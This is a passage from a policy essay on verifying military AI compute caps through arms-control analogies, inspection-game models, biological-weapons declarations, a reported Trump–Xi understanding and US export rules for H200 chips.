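| START (1991) | Agreed number for each type | 1, 8 or 10 warheads, with exceptions for large fleets |
| Moscow Treaty (2002) | No common counting rule | The United States counted weapons stored at bomber bases; Russia counted no bomber weapons |
| New START (2010) | Actual number, which the owner declared and the other side spot-checked | 1 warhead |

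The Moscow Treaty resembles the rule of counting only declared military use, but it was weaker because each side could define what it was declaring. New START restored common definitions. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the treaty remained in force until February 5, 2026, although Russia announced in 2023 that it was suspending implementation.

### Why negotiators chose fixed numbers

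Of these treaties, New START best illustrates the choice, because it counted the actual warheads on missiles but assigned a fixed number to each bomber. Up to ten times a year, inspectors could visit a base, receive a list of how many warheads each missile there carried, pick one missile at random and check it. They never counted the whole force, but the chance that they would pick an overloaded missile was supposed to deter cheating.

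This didn't work for bombers, because neither country kept nuclear weapons on them day to day. The Congressional Research Service explains that inspectors would have found every bomber empty, so the parties had to choose an arbitrary number.

The bombers' weapons were in storage bunkers, often at the same bases. Kristensen (2010) reports, citing American officials, that the United States wanted to count the real number of bomber weapons but Russia refused in order to keep inspectors out of the bunkers. The airplanes were also empty, so both explanations are probably right.

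The fixed number avoided this dispute but made the count less accurate. Kristensen estimated in 2010 that the rule would have counted about 1,650 of 2,100 deployed American warheads and 1,740 of 2,600 Russian ones. It would have left out 1,310 in total, more than all the other nuclear-armed states had combined. He called the rule "fake" and asked why the number was one, when negotiators could have chosen 10, as for some bombers under START, or 12, a typical load.

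His criticism matters for compute because a fixed number also affects behavior. The treaty counted a bomber as one warhead whether its base stored one weapon for it or twenty, so neither side had a reason to store fewer. Each side could also use the room this left under the limit to put more warheads on missiles.

### Would a fixed number work for clusters?

Verifiers can count a cluster's chips more easily than they can check its jobs. Under a fixed count, they could multiply each cluster's capacity by an agreed share without inspecting job logs. At a 20% share, a cluster with a capacity of 100,000 H100-equivalents would count as 20,000.

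The cruise missile is perhaps the weapon most like an AI chip. According to the preface to a monograph by Huisken, nobody could reliably determine a cruise missile's range or type of warhead from its exterior, its test flights or the platform that carried it. Negotiators still found a way to count cruise missiles on heavy bombers, by assigning them to the airplane.

A missile's physical design limited how many warheads it could carry, and negotiators could base the number they assigned it on tests or throw-weight. Anywhere from none to all of a cluster's work can be military, so its hardware provides no basis for counting 20% of its capacity as military rather than 5% or 80%. States could estimate an average from past use, but they would need reliable information about that use.

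The United States and the Soviet Union also had forces of similar size, with 10,563 and 10,271 warheads under START's counting rules in September 1990. Their bomber discounts were similar too, and could leave about 1,500 American (150 × 10) and 1,440 Soviet (180 × 8) cruise missiles out of the count. The crude count did little harm because both sides gained or lost about the same amount from it.

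Applying the same percentage to every country can give misleading totals when their AI industries differ. Suppose that two states each accept a cap of 1 million H100-equivalents of military compute and agree to count 20% of every cluster as military. One has 8 million H100-equivalents, almost all in commercial use, and the other has 2 million. The first would be counted as having 1.6 million and exceed the cap even if its military used none, while the second would be counted as having only 400,000 even if its military used all 2 million. States could negotiate a different percentage for each country, but they would then have to argue about how much compute each civilian economy needs, which a fixed percentage was supposed to avoid.

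Almost everything START counted was already a weapon or its launcher, so if the rule assigned too many warheads to a missile, an armed force lost some of its permitted arsenal. If a rule counts too much of a cluster as military, a hospital group could be unable to rent computing because its provider has reached a military cap. This is probably the best reason to treat confirmed civilian jobs differently from unexplained ones, instead of counting the same share of every cluster as military.

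SALT II's observable differences are also hard to apply to AI clusters. A cluster without fast connections between its racks would be poorly suited to a large training run. This functional difference could support an exemption from a rule about large training runs, but it wouldn't show that the cluster is civilian, because an army could still use it to run existing models. Satellites can't see the cables, so verifiers would need access to the building and some assurance that nobody installs the missing connections after they leave.

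Negotiated exemptions, like the one for the Tupolev-142, seem easier to copy. States could list a few weather centers or university clusters by name and agree not to count them, perhaps with conditions on who may use them.

START's treatment of conversions would also transfer well. If a state gave a bomber long-range cruise missiles, which raised its count, it only had to notify the other side. As the Federation of American Scientists puts it, there was "no cheating scenario" in such a change. A conversion that lowered the count took effect only after an inspection, or after 20 days if the other side didn't inspect. For compute under a cap, states could likewise immediately accept a statement that a civilian cluster has become military, but wait for an inspection before accepting the reverse.

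### Presuming that the excess is military

A rebuttable presumption would start with the whole-excess rule and let the operator lower the count with evidence. The example cluster would start at 40%. If electricity records that the operator doesn't control showed that 20 of the 30 unexplained points were idle, the count would fall to 20%, just within the cap. If the operator could also account for the remaining 10 points, the count would fall to 10%.

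The best argument for presuming that unexplained hours are military is that the operator has the evidence. It knows its customers and can keep records as the work happens, whereas a neighboring government may have only a capacity estimate and a suspicion. If unexplained hours counted as civilian, the operator would do best to keep as few records as possible. Counting them as military gives it a reason to keep records. Under a cap, the consequences of a mistake are also limited, because the operator loses some permitted capacity and can regain it with evidence.

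Arms control offers precedents for placing the burden on the owner. Under START, empty silos counted as full, and bombers that the other side couldn't distinguish from cruise missile carriers counted as carriers. Any type of long-range air-launched cruise missile that a state had tested from a heavy bomber by the end of 1988 counted as nuclear, even if it was not. A newer type was exempt only if it was non-nuclear and distinguishable from the nuclear types.

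START had something like a rebuttal. Satellite images couldn't show whether a launch canister held a real missile or a training model. According to the Federation of American Scientists, if one side saw a canister at an undeclared site, the other would be expected to show that it didn't contain a real missile, perhaps by offering a special visit.

The best argument against the presumption is that it will usually be wrong. In the previous section's invented figures, only 17% of clusters with a large excess hid military work. Even if those clusters used their entire excess for it, the average military share among clusters like the example would be about 15% (10 + 0.17 × 30), far below the 40% that the presumption assigns. Defenders can answer that a counting rule doesn't have to be a good estimate, and that the rule counting each bomber as one warhead wasn't one either. But that rule favored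 the owner by undercounting warheads, while the presumption would usually overcount military use.

Innocent operators may also be unable to rebut the presumption. A silo's owner can open it to show that it's empty, but a cluster's operator can't show inspectors what its chips were doing last March except through logs it produced itself. If inspectors accept those logs, the presumption achieves little, and if they don't, an honest operator may have no other evidence. An operator with a secret commercial project can clear itself only by revealing the customer or the work, so a rival state might challenge clusters just to learn about them. Large companies could afford to install independent meters and prepare confidential reviews, but a university might not.

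The presumption also does not stop false civilian labels. In the example with 20 points of hidden military work, falsely labeling that work as civilian cuts the count from 40% to 20%. A clever violator would do this, so most of the burden of proof would fall on honest operators with idle chips.

The presumption seems justified under a cap if it applies only to excess above an allowance for normal idle time, and if operators know in advance which independent records they need. With an allowance of 10 percentage points, the example cluster would start at 30% instead of 40%. Inspectors would still have to sample the declared civilian work, because the operator could otherwise shift excess hours into it. The presumption is much harder to justify under a civilian-only license, where any unexplained excess would be a breach and the operator might lose all access to chips.

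### Which AI proposals need such a rule

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* proposes a system to monitor compute use in military AI development across participating countries. Of the proposals, this one most clearly needs an attribution rule. The paper defines military AI systems as those that a state's military institutions develop, operate or use. That definition covers the example cluster's 10% of declared military use, but the paper gives no rule for dividing a shared cluster or assigning its excess.

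The definition also doesn't settle the case, mentioned earlier, of a civilian model that an army later adopts. The model becomes a military AI system once the army uses it, but the paper doesn't specify whether the model's training compute also becomes military.

Other proposals focus on dangerous AI projects regardless of who runs them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe states deterring each other from racing toward AI dominance by threatening to sabotage such projects. They want more transparency into data centers and better tracking of chips. A company's project could alarm a rival state as much as an army's could, so this deterrence doesn't depend on calculating a military share. But a state considering sabotage would still have to judge what an unexplained part of a cluster is doing, and Hendrycks and colleagues list defining escalation thresholds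 among the problems with no neat technical solution.

A general halt on advanced AI development would also avoid most of the counting. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) favor building the capacity for such a halt. One of their research questions is which compute governments would need to monitor during it. If the halt applied equally to companies and armies, the answer could depend on a cluster's size and capabilities instead of its customers.

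Operators under a cap on military compute want their unexplained hours to count as civilian. If a halt exempted defense work, they would want those hours to count as military instead. A presumption that the excess is military would then exempt hours nobody had explained, so states would need to presume that unexplained hours are civilian until the operator proves otherwise.

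## Whether a self-declaration can be accepted without verification

Six of the eight attribution rules use the operator's own figure for its military work, so their results are only as accurate as that figure. The example cluster's operator declares 10%, and nobody outside the company has checked it.

The argument against accepting a self-declaration without verification is that a dishonest operator would declare the same thing as an honest one. In the earlier invented figures, 50 of 1,000 clusters hide military work. If all 1,000 operators declare that they have reported everything, 50 of those declarations are false. A government that expected 5% of operators to cheat before reading the declarations should still expect 5% afterwards.

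Declarations become informative when they are harder for cheats to make than for honest operators. Suppose 50 of 1,000 operators are cheating. If every operator had to attach its customer contracts, and half of the cheats couldn't produce convincing ones, 975 operators would file complete declarations, of which 25 (2.6%) would be false.

An operator's admission of military use is an exception, because it has no reason to exaggerate that use under a cap on military compute. Other states can therefore believe that the example cluster's military share is at least the declared 10%, but it could be higher.

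### How likely detection has to be

The risk of getting caught can give a state or operator a reason to be honest. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, sets out a simple model of this. A state that complies gets 0. A state that cheats gains G if inspectors miss the violation and loses L if they catch it. If p is the chance of detection, cheating is worth on average

(1 − p) × G − p × L.

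Honesty pays if this is below zero, which means that

p > G ÷ (G + L).

| Loss if caught, compared with the gain if missed | Detection chance needed for honesty to pay |
|---|---|
| A quarter of the gain | more than 80% |
| Equal to the gain | more than 50% |
| 4 times the gain | more than 20% |
| 9 times the gain | more than 10% |
| 99 times the gain | more than 1% |

Avenhaus gets a similar result for ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where the share of passengers to check is the fare divided by the fine. With a €3 fare and a €60 fine, that is 5%. He adds that habitual fare dodgers often recognize the inspectors and get away, so the checks are less random than they look. An operator that knows which week inspectors will arrive has the same advantage.

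Under this model, inspectors don't need to see everything, which is encouraging for compute. Suppose an operator has falsely labeled 1% of its civilian chip-hours. Inspectors who examine 23 randomly chosen chip-hours have a 20.6% chance of sampling at least one false entry, which is just enough if L is four times G. If they recognize military work only half the time when they see it, they need to examine 45. Recognizing military work is the hard part, because military and civilian models go through much the same training on the same chips.

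Detection also has to lead to a penalty. When L is four times G, the chance of detection needed to deter a violation rises from 20% to 40% if other states punish only half of the violations they detect and the violator otherwise keeps its gain. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, recall that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the political will to enforce it.

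False alarms raise the requirement too, because they make honesty less rewarding. If an honest state faces a false accusation with probability α and loses F each time, Avenhaus's condition becomes

p > (G + α × F) ÷ (G + L).

False alarms raise the detection rate needed to deter violations, because they penalize parties that comply. If a party caught violating loses four times what it would gain by going undetected, inspectors have to catch more than 20% of violations when there are no false alarms. That threshold rises to 28% if 20% of inspections of compliant parties produce a false alarm and each false alarm leads to a loss of twice that gain.

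False alarms also weaken the inspector's incentive to inspect. Once an inspector is sure that a state is honest, further inspections can only produce false alarms, so the inspector would rather stop, which makes cheating worthwhile again. Avenhaus proposes that the inspector commit credibly and in advance to inspecting. A compute agreement could do this by fixing a number of inspections per year that governments can't quietly drop when relations are good.

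Nobody knows G and L for military compute, and a government that expects AI to decide a war may put G very high. The inspector can plan its visits without knowing either value. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) models an inspector with a limited number of inspections over several periods. In that model, the best inspection strategy depends only on how many inspections and periods remain, but whether the inspections deter anyone still depends on G and L.

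If the chance of detection is zero, cheating is worth G regardless of the penalty. The state then needs some other incentive to declare honestly. For example, it may have no use for what it has promised to give up, or its officials may refuse to sign false statements.

### When an unverified declaration is still useful

Governments accept some declarations without sending inspectors, and this can be reasonable when a false declaration would matter little. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, observe that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one hidden weapon changes the balance of power far less if the state already has a hundred. Similarly, an unreported 1% of one cluster matters little under a generous cap on military compute, but it matters more under a civilian-only license or if an operator leaves 1% unreported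 at every cluster it owns.

A declaration is also safer to accept if other states can observe the facts themselves. Coe and Vaynman call an agreement without inspections a "closed deal", and their example is the naval treaties between the world wars. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, where spies and journalists could see them. In 1932 the British Admiralty considered inspections "clearly unnecessary" for checking the number of ships or the size of their guns. Small violations of the tonnage limits could escape notice, but the Admiralty thought they hardly mattered.

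The same governments failed to agree on limits for air forces, partly because factories making civilian aircraft could quickly switch to military ones. Large AI clusters resemble battleships in that other states can estimate their capacity, so those states could accept a declared capacity that fell within the margin of error of their own estimate. But clusters also resemble aircraft factories, because they could switch from civilian to military use, and other states can't see what they are running.

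Fear of later exposure can keep a state honest in its declaration even before anyone verifies it. In one of Avenhaus's models, a thorough inspection at the end of the year is certain to reveal any violation. If the penalty exceeds what the state could gain by cheating all year, the state complies even without earlier inspections. Since AI chips keep no record of past jobs, later exposure would have to come from preserved logs, former employees, customers or the trained model itself, so it is far from certain.

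Finally, an unverified declaration is more useful if it is specific enough for later evidence to contradict it. "Our cluster serves civilian purposes" commits the operator to very little. If the operator instead lists its customers and their chip-hours for each month, investigators can compare the list with the customers' own accounts, the electricity bill and next year's declaration. Iraq unintentionally made a checkable claim of this kind when it declared how much growth medium its hospitals used, because the figure was too low to explain the country's imports.

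### The biological declarations

The Biological Weapons Convention is a long-running test of unverified declarations, because it has no standing inspectorate to check compliance. According to the United Nations (2025), it bans biological weapons and requires states to destroy or convert any they have, refrain from helping others acquire them, prohibit them at home and consult one another.

Instead, states submit annual reports, known as confidence-building measures (CBMs), on their biological activities. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit* sets an April 15 deadline for information on the previous calendar year, but the Unit also accepts late reports, which it calls much better than none. The public can read a report only if the state consents, according to the Unit's *CBM Report Submissions*.

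*BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, calls the reports a promising tool but says they have been limited by problems including low participation, doubts about completeness and accuracy, a lack of analysis and restricted access. These weaknesses make contradictions hard to find. For example, a laboratory's disappearance from a state's reports can be noticed only if the state reports every year and somebody compares the reports.

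The other conditions don't hold well either. The stakes are high, and a small laboratory is harder to observe than a shipyard. A state that learned of a false report could raise it in consultations, but neither the reports nor the consultations carry a penalty. A state with a secret weapons program can leave it out of its declarations. The declarations are probably most useful for honest states that want to explain an unusual laboratory before a neighbor becomes alarmed.

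In 2022, governments set up a working group to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Its chair circulated a draft in July 2025 that included possible legally binding measures, according to CBW Events (2025). The group was still meeting in August 2026, when CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) listed confidence-building and transparency among its seven topics. AI negotiators who plan to start with voluntary declarations and add verification later should expect the second step to take a long time.

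### The Trump–Xi understanding

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Bessent added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

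VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a more general account of Xi's position from Xinhua, China's state news agency, which said the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* reports that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

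This is a weaker basis for trust than the biological declarations, because there is no agreed text that later evidence could contradict. Bessent's two sentences describe different commitments. A drone that selects a minor target by itself would break a commitment to involve humans in "any" military decision, but it might not break one that covers only "major" actions. Neither side has defined how much a human must do, so an officer who approves a hundred machine recommendations in a minute might count as involved.

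Outsiders couldn't easily observe a violation. A missile launch looks the same whether a person or a program ordered it, and evidence of which one did would be on some of a country's most secret computers. No one has announced a penalty for a violation.

The understanding may still have some value, because both governments have their own reason to keep control of their weapons, as a machine's mistake could start a war that neither wants. But they had this incentive before Shenzhen, and it may weaken in a crisis. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations.

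The two governments could make the understanding more useful without inspections by publishing a common text with definitions and examples. They might also question each other through the AI safety channel that they agreed to set up in September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Even then, the understanding would not reveal how many chip-hours either army uses, because it concerns decisions rather than computing.

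### Why states refuse inspections

Inspections are the obvious remedy for weak declarations, and Coe and Vaynman explain why states often don't allow them. Arms races cost both sides money, so both should prefer an agreement with enough monitoring to deter cheating. But inspectors who come to look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base or discover how weak its defenses are.

In their model, one state may secretly arm and the other may try to notice. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, a state will comply if

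[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × W − k,

where:

- λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds within one period
- τ is the chance that the other side notices an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded
- S is what the state can gain from keeping the agreement
- W is how much better off it would be with the new weapons than after getting caught
- k is the cost of trying.

The left side is the expected loss from cheating. The state loses the agreement's benefits if its new weapons become known or the other side notices the attempt. The right side is the expected gain.

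Some invented values show why speed matters. Let S be 10, W be 30 and k be 1. If an attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, the other side has to notice at least 11% of unfinished attempts. If the chance is 30%, it has to notice at least 71%. Because operators can switch clusters to military work quickly, agreements on compute may need monitoring that detects a share near the higher figure.

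More monitoring increases τ, but it can also give the inspecting state a military advantage. Beyond some point, that state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. An agreement is possible only if the minimum openness that deters cheating is below the maximum that is safe. Coe and Vaynman show that, without this trade-off between transparency and security, an agreement would always be possible in their model and monitoring would never need to be perfect.

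Iraq after 1991 shows that a government can have reasons to refuse inspection other than hiding weapons. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programs also handled his personal security. He therefore had reason to keep inspectors out of his palaces even when the palaces contained no weapons, but senior American officials took his refusals as evidence of guilt. A company or government that refuses to open an AI cluster might likewise be protecting a valuable model or an unrelated intelligence program.

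Sometimes the secret a government wants to protect is a weakness. Britain opposed inspections between the world wars partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and it feared that France would stop relying on British protection if the French found out. A government might be just as embarrassed by a national AI cluster that was mostly broken or empty.

Coe and Vaynman's cases support the claim that leaders worry about this trade-off, though it is hard to separate this worry from ordinary reluctance to disarm. They also assume in their model that monitoring can miss violations but never produces false alarms. That is too optimistic for AI clusters, since most clusters with a large excess in the invented figures used earlier involved no violation. False alarms would further narrow the range of workable agreements.

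### The same problem in an AI cluster

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this argument to a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each side would declare in advance any AI training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. The agreement would not limit the size of the runs, since its only purpose is to avoid surprises.

To check that a run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might ask how many chips were used, how they were connected, how busy they were, what traffic crossed the network and what the job involved. Daley points out that the answers could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilize its computing, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a leading laboratory organizes its training. A check on the military share of a cluster would reveal even more, because inspectors would also have to learn who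 the customers are.

He expects the problem to feed on itself:

1. A state that fears spying gives the monitors less data.
2. With less data, the other side is less certain about compliance.
3. Politicians who distrust the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stricter verification.
4. Stricter verification requires more access, which increases the fear of spying.

Better AI analysis can help monitors detect a forbidden run, but it can also help them infer secrets from reports that look harmless. A series of reports on total chip use might reveal when a laboratory runs its experiments, especially when combined with satellite images and job advertisements. States also have to consider what future AI systems could infer from data that the other side has stored.

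Daley doesn't estimate how strong any of these effects are, so the spiral is plausible but not established. A better monitor makes agreement harder only if the harm from its extra leaks outweighs the benefit of its extra detection. His history of the nuclear test ban supports the point about politics. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. According to Daley, both numbers were judgments about how much uncertainty a government should tolerate, not the results of technical calculations. The negotiators eventually agreed on a treaty that left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

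### Whether anyone can count and cap AI

Dodge and Hochberg reject the whole project. They argue that it is a "category error" to count and cap AI as if it were a class of weapons, because AI is a general-purpose technology like an industrial base. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon, with no change in inventory for an inspector to find. They conclude that chip-hours, model weights and engineering talent are all unsuitable for inspections or ceilings. (They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, from ideas that came up in a conversation with one of them.)

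Some opponents of an agreement expect it to bind only one side. They argue that American companies would obey it because courts would enforce it, while China's government would sign and cheat. They would rather deny China and its allies chips, manufacturing tools and cloud access.

The example shows why counting use is difficult, but inspectors can still count chips, because they can read an H100's serial number whether it is processing a legal brief or an email. The objection therefore doesn't rule out a limit on a country's total chips. It applies more to a cap on military compute, which requires knowing what the chips did and for whom.

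Dodge and Hochberg's own policy has a similar weakness. To keep China from renting American chips through the cloud, a government has to identify the customers and detect front companies. Dodge and Hochberg describe smuggling and remote access that current enforcement fails to stop. If the evidence is good enough to enforce export controls, some of it should be good enough to check a declaration. If it isn't, both approaches have a serious problem, although a government can tighten its own export controls without China's consent.

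The claim that China would cheat is a strong reason to reject unverified promises, but a weaker reason to reject an agreement whose inspections would probably detect cheating, unless nobody would punish the violation. Another part of the general-purpose argument, that compute may stop indicating a model's capabilities, is harder to answer. Daley accepts monitoring training compute for now, but he notes that more efficient methods could let a run below the threshold produce a model the threshold was meant to catch. Capabilities can also improve through longer reasoning after training. Negotiators could revise the threshold regularly, but each revision would reopen the political argument about what is adequate.

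Another reply is to make military AI easier to recognize. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards such as distinct hardware or watermarks for military systems. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid exclusion from valuable markets. If military work had to run on distinct chips, inspectors could count those chips without examining what they were running. A state could still secretly run military work on ordinary chips, so the standards would mainly help inspectors check the military work it was willing to separate.

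### Checks that reveal only the answer

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles shows that designers can sometimes reduce the trade-off between verification and secrecy. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept such inspections of their own factories either. The negotiations succeeded after the United States proposed continuous access to only one factory. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the factory was banned, without revealing technical details of permitted ones.

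Coe and Vaynman also credit a change in Moscow, where political leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, whose exposure would be embarrassing but wouldn't affect the balance of power. Both sides understood that the limited inspections could miss some violations, and accepted this risk because the chance of detection was still high enough.

An equivalent for AI would examine a cluster's jobs inside a sealed system and send out only "compliant" or "not compliant". Daley calls the general requirement "filterability", meaning that monitors can separate the answer from the secrets, and the inspected side can verify what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but considers this approach unproven for a whole agreement against a hostile state.

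Inspectors can work out a secret from yes-or-no answers if they may ask enough questions. If they could ask whether a cluster's military share is above any percentage they choose, they could start with 50%, then try 25% or 75%, and so on. Seven answers would give them the share to within one percentage point. An agreement should therefore fix the question in advance, such as whether the share is above the 20% cap, and limit how often inspectors can ask it.

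A trusted third party could do a similar job by inspecting the cluster and reporting only whether it complies. Coe and Vaynman consider this a possible way around the trade-off, provided both sides trust the inspector to be competent and discreet. Iraq's experience with infiltrated inspection teams suggests that this trust would be hard to earn.

### Between trust and full inspection

States don't have to treat every part of a declaration in the same way. They can match the check to the fact and to what the declaring party would gain by lying:

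| Treatment | Evidence besides the declaration | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept it | None | Admissions that raise the operator's own military count | Gives only a minimum |
| Accept it and compare | Satellite images, sales records, earlier declarations | Approximate capacity of large sites | Shows little about use |
| Accept it for now | Sealed records that inspectors can open later | Civilian work with commercial secrets | The records may be false from the start |
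| Spot-check it | Yes-or-no results for randomly chosen jobs | Declared civilian use in large clusters | Both sides must trust the equipment |
| Inspect fully | Jobs, customers, hardware and staff | Cases where other evidence conflicts | Exposes the most secrets |

For the example cluster, other states could accept the declared 10% military use as a minimum, compare the declared capacity with satellite estimates, and require at least sealed records for the declared 60% civilian use.

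Opening those records at random may be enough to deter cheating. Suppose that inspectors open the records of one cluster in four each year, recognize 90% of the violations in them, and wrongly accuse 20% of the honest operators they examine. A cheating operator then has a 22.5% chance of being caught, and an honest one has a 5% chance of being falsely accused. Under the earlier penalties, operators do better by being honest if the chance of detection exceeds 22%, so this inspection rate is just high enough. If the inspectors recognized only 80% of violations, the chance of detection would fall to 20%, and they would have to open more records.

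The level of checking can also depend on an operator's past conduct. *Recursive Inspection Games* notes that a violator may face much tighter surveillance once inspectors have identified it. An operator whose sealed records proved false could be required to accept spot checks at all its clusters. An operator that refused to open its records might have an innocent reason, so it could first offer other evidence, such as electricity data or a third-party review. Until it did, other states could exclude the unconfirmed hours from its civilian total without accusing it of lying.

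## Declared civilian use in export controls on computers

Export officials usually have to judge a declaration of civilian use before the computer has run any jobs. They have no records to sample, so they rely on the buyer's promises, what they know about the machine and any conditions they can attach to the sale. American officials did this in the 1970s with individual computers for weather forecasting, and they now do it with AI chips.

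### Computers for weather forecasting

For three years in the 1970s the Soviet Union tried to buy a Cyber 76, a $13 million computer made by the American company Control Data. The declared purpose was a worldwide weather forecasting system sponsored by the United Nations. Time reported that, as safeguards, Control Data offered to have its own technicians look after the machine in Moscow and to program it to raise an alarm at the first attempt to change its task.

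Pentagon scientists still objected. The US government was already using an earlier model, the Cyber 74, to interpret satellite data, break codes and analyze reports on Soviet submarines. President Jimmy Carter favored the sale at first but came to doubt it, and the license was refused.

The objections in Time's account concern the computer's potential military uses. The account includes no estimate of how much of the computer's capacity the forecasts would have used, so the case isn't a clear precedent for objecting to capacity beyond a declared need. Spare capacity would still have been valuable. The Cyber 76 could perform up to 12 million operations per second, against 1.5 million for the best computer in the Soviet Ryad series, which wasn't yet in service. At those speeds, the Cyber could do in three hours what the best Ryad could do in a day.

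Resident technicians might have noticed three missing hours, because they would have been watching one machine in one room. Weather forecasting is also easier to check than most work, since it follows a timetable and produces public results. But the Soviet government could have expelled the technicians and kept the computer. An alarm would have had the same weakness, because it could not undo the sale after revealing a violation.

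Neither safeguard would have prevented copying. A Western expert on Soviet computers told Time that Moscow seemed to be buying samples of the most advanced Western machines it could get, to use as patterns for its own. The Ryad computers were close copies of the IBM 360, made after Soviet agents apparently stole one from West Germany in the late 1960s. Even if the Cyber 76 had been used only for weather work, as declared, Soviet engineers could still have learned from it how to build computers for the army.

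In the late 1980s the United States agreed to sell India a Cray supercomputer for forecasting the monsoon. India had asked for the two-processor X-MP/24, but the United States would sell only the one-processor X-MP/14. A smaller machine leaves less spare capacity to monitor, but the seller has to estimate the buyer's civilian need, and even a small machine can do other work between forecasts.

A license officer could treat an AI cluster the same way. If an operator applied for 100,000 chips and its declared civilian work would fill only 60% of them, the officer could approve 60,000. But civilian demand for AI grows so fast that the officer might have to approve the other 40,000 within a year, or else force an honest company to turn customers away.

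### What an H200 exporter has to certify

The January 15, 2026 rule on sales to China and Macau replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips such as the H200. Besides the limit of 21,000 TPP, a chip's memory bandwidth (how fast it can exchange data with its memory) has to be below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires information on these subjects:

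| Subject | Who provides the information | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Exporter, then an independent laboratory | TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed; the exporter also states peak power use |
| American supply | Exporter | Sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them |
| Volume | Exporter | Exports of the product to China and Macau are at most half of shipments to American customers |
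| Military use | Exporter | The chips are not for military or military-intelligence users or uses, or for weapons of mass destruction, and such users will not get remote access |
| Customers | Buyer, through the exporter | How the buyer screens its customers, and which remote users have ties to China, Russia or six other places |
| Security | Buyer, through the exporter | How the buyer physically protects the chips |

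Only the chips' performance must be independently tested before export. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there, and have no financial stake in the sale. It chooses a representative sample from each batch and checks that the chips perform no better than the application states. This should catch an exporter that ships a faster chip labeled as an H200, but it can't show how the chip will be used.

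To judge how the hardware will be used, officials depend on assurances from buyers and exporters. The buyer tells the exporter who its customers are, and the exporter passes this on to BIS. BIS says it will "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications by any methods it thinks appropriate. This could mean inspections in China or a search of company records in Washington. BIS expected the rule to bring 100 more license applications a year and estimated that the extra paperwork would take 28.3 hours in total, or 17 minutes per application. That might be enough time to fill in the form, but it is too little to investigate a cloud company's customers.

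If the buyer or end user rents out computing, the exporter must also verify that model weights trained on the chips won't go to undisclosed users and that military users won't get remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. Without the second condition, an army could send questions to a model that stayed on the company's servers. A company that trains models only for itself falls under the general promise about military use, which is less specific about what happens to a model years later.

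### Half of American sales

The volume cap compares the total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau with the total shipped to American customers since the product's commercial launch in the United States:

TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × TPP shipped to American customers.

The rule's introduction describes the cap in terms of product shipped instead of TPP, but the two measures are equivalent for a single model of chip. An H200 has about the same TPP as an H100. Once American customers had received 200,000 H200s, the cap would allow 100,000 in China, as many chips as the example cluster has. The allowance would grow as American customers bought more.

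BIS says it wants to prevent the destination country's advanced computing from exceeding American capabilities or supply. The cap may help with that, at least for each product it covers, but it is not based on how much computing Chinese hospitals, banks or app makers need. If Chinese customers had civilian work for only 20,000 of the 100,000 H200s, the sale would still comply with the cap, although 80% of the capacity would have no declared purpose.

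The January rule also has no method for handling an unexplained excess like the example cluster's 30%. An official could ask about it when reviewing the buyer's next application, but the rule doesn't require the buyer to account for its chip-hours or show that its civilian work fills the capacity it already has.

### Renting instead of buying

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could often rent one abroad and use it remotely. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the American law firm Wiley, explains that BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export.

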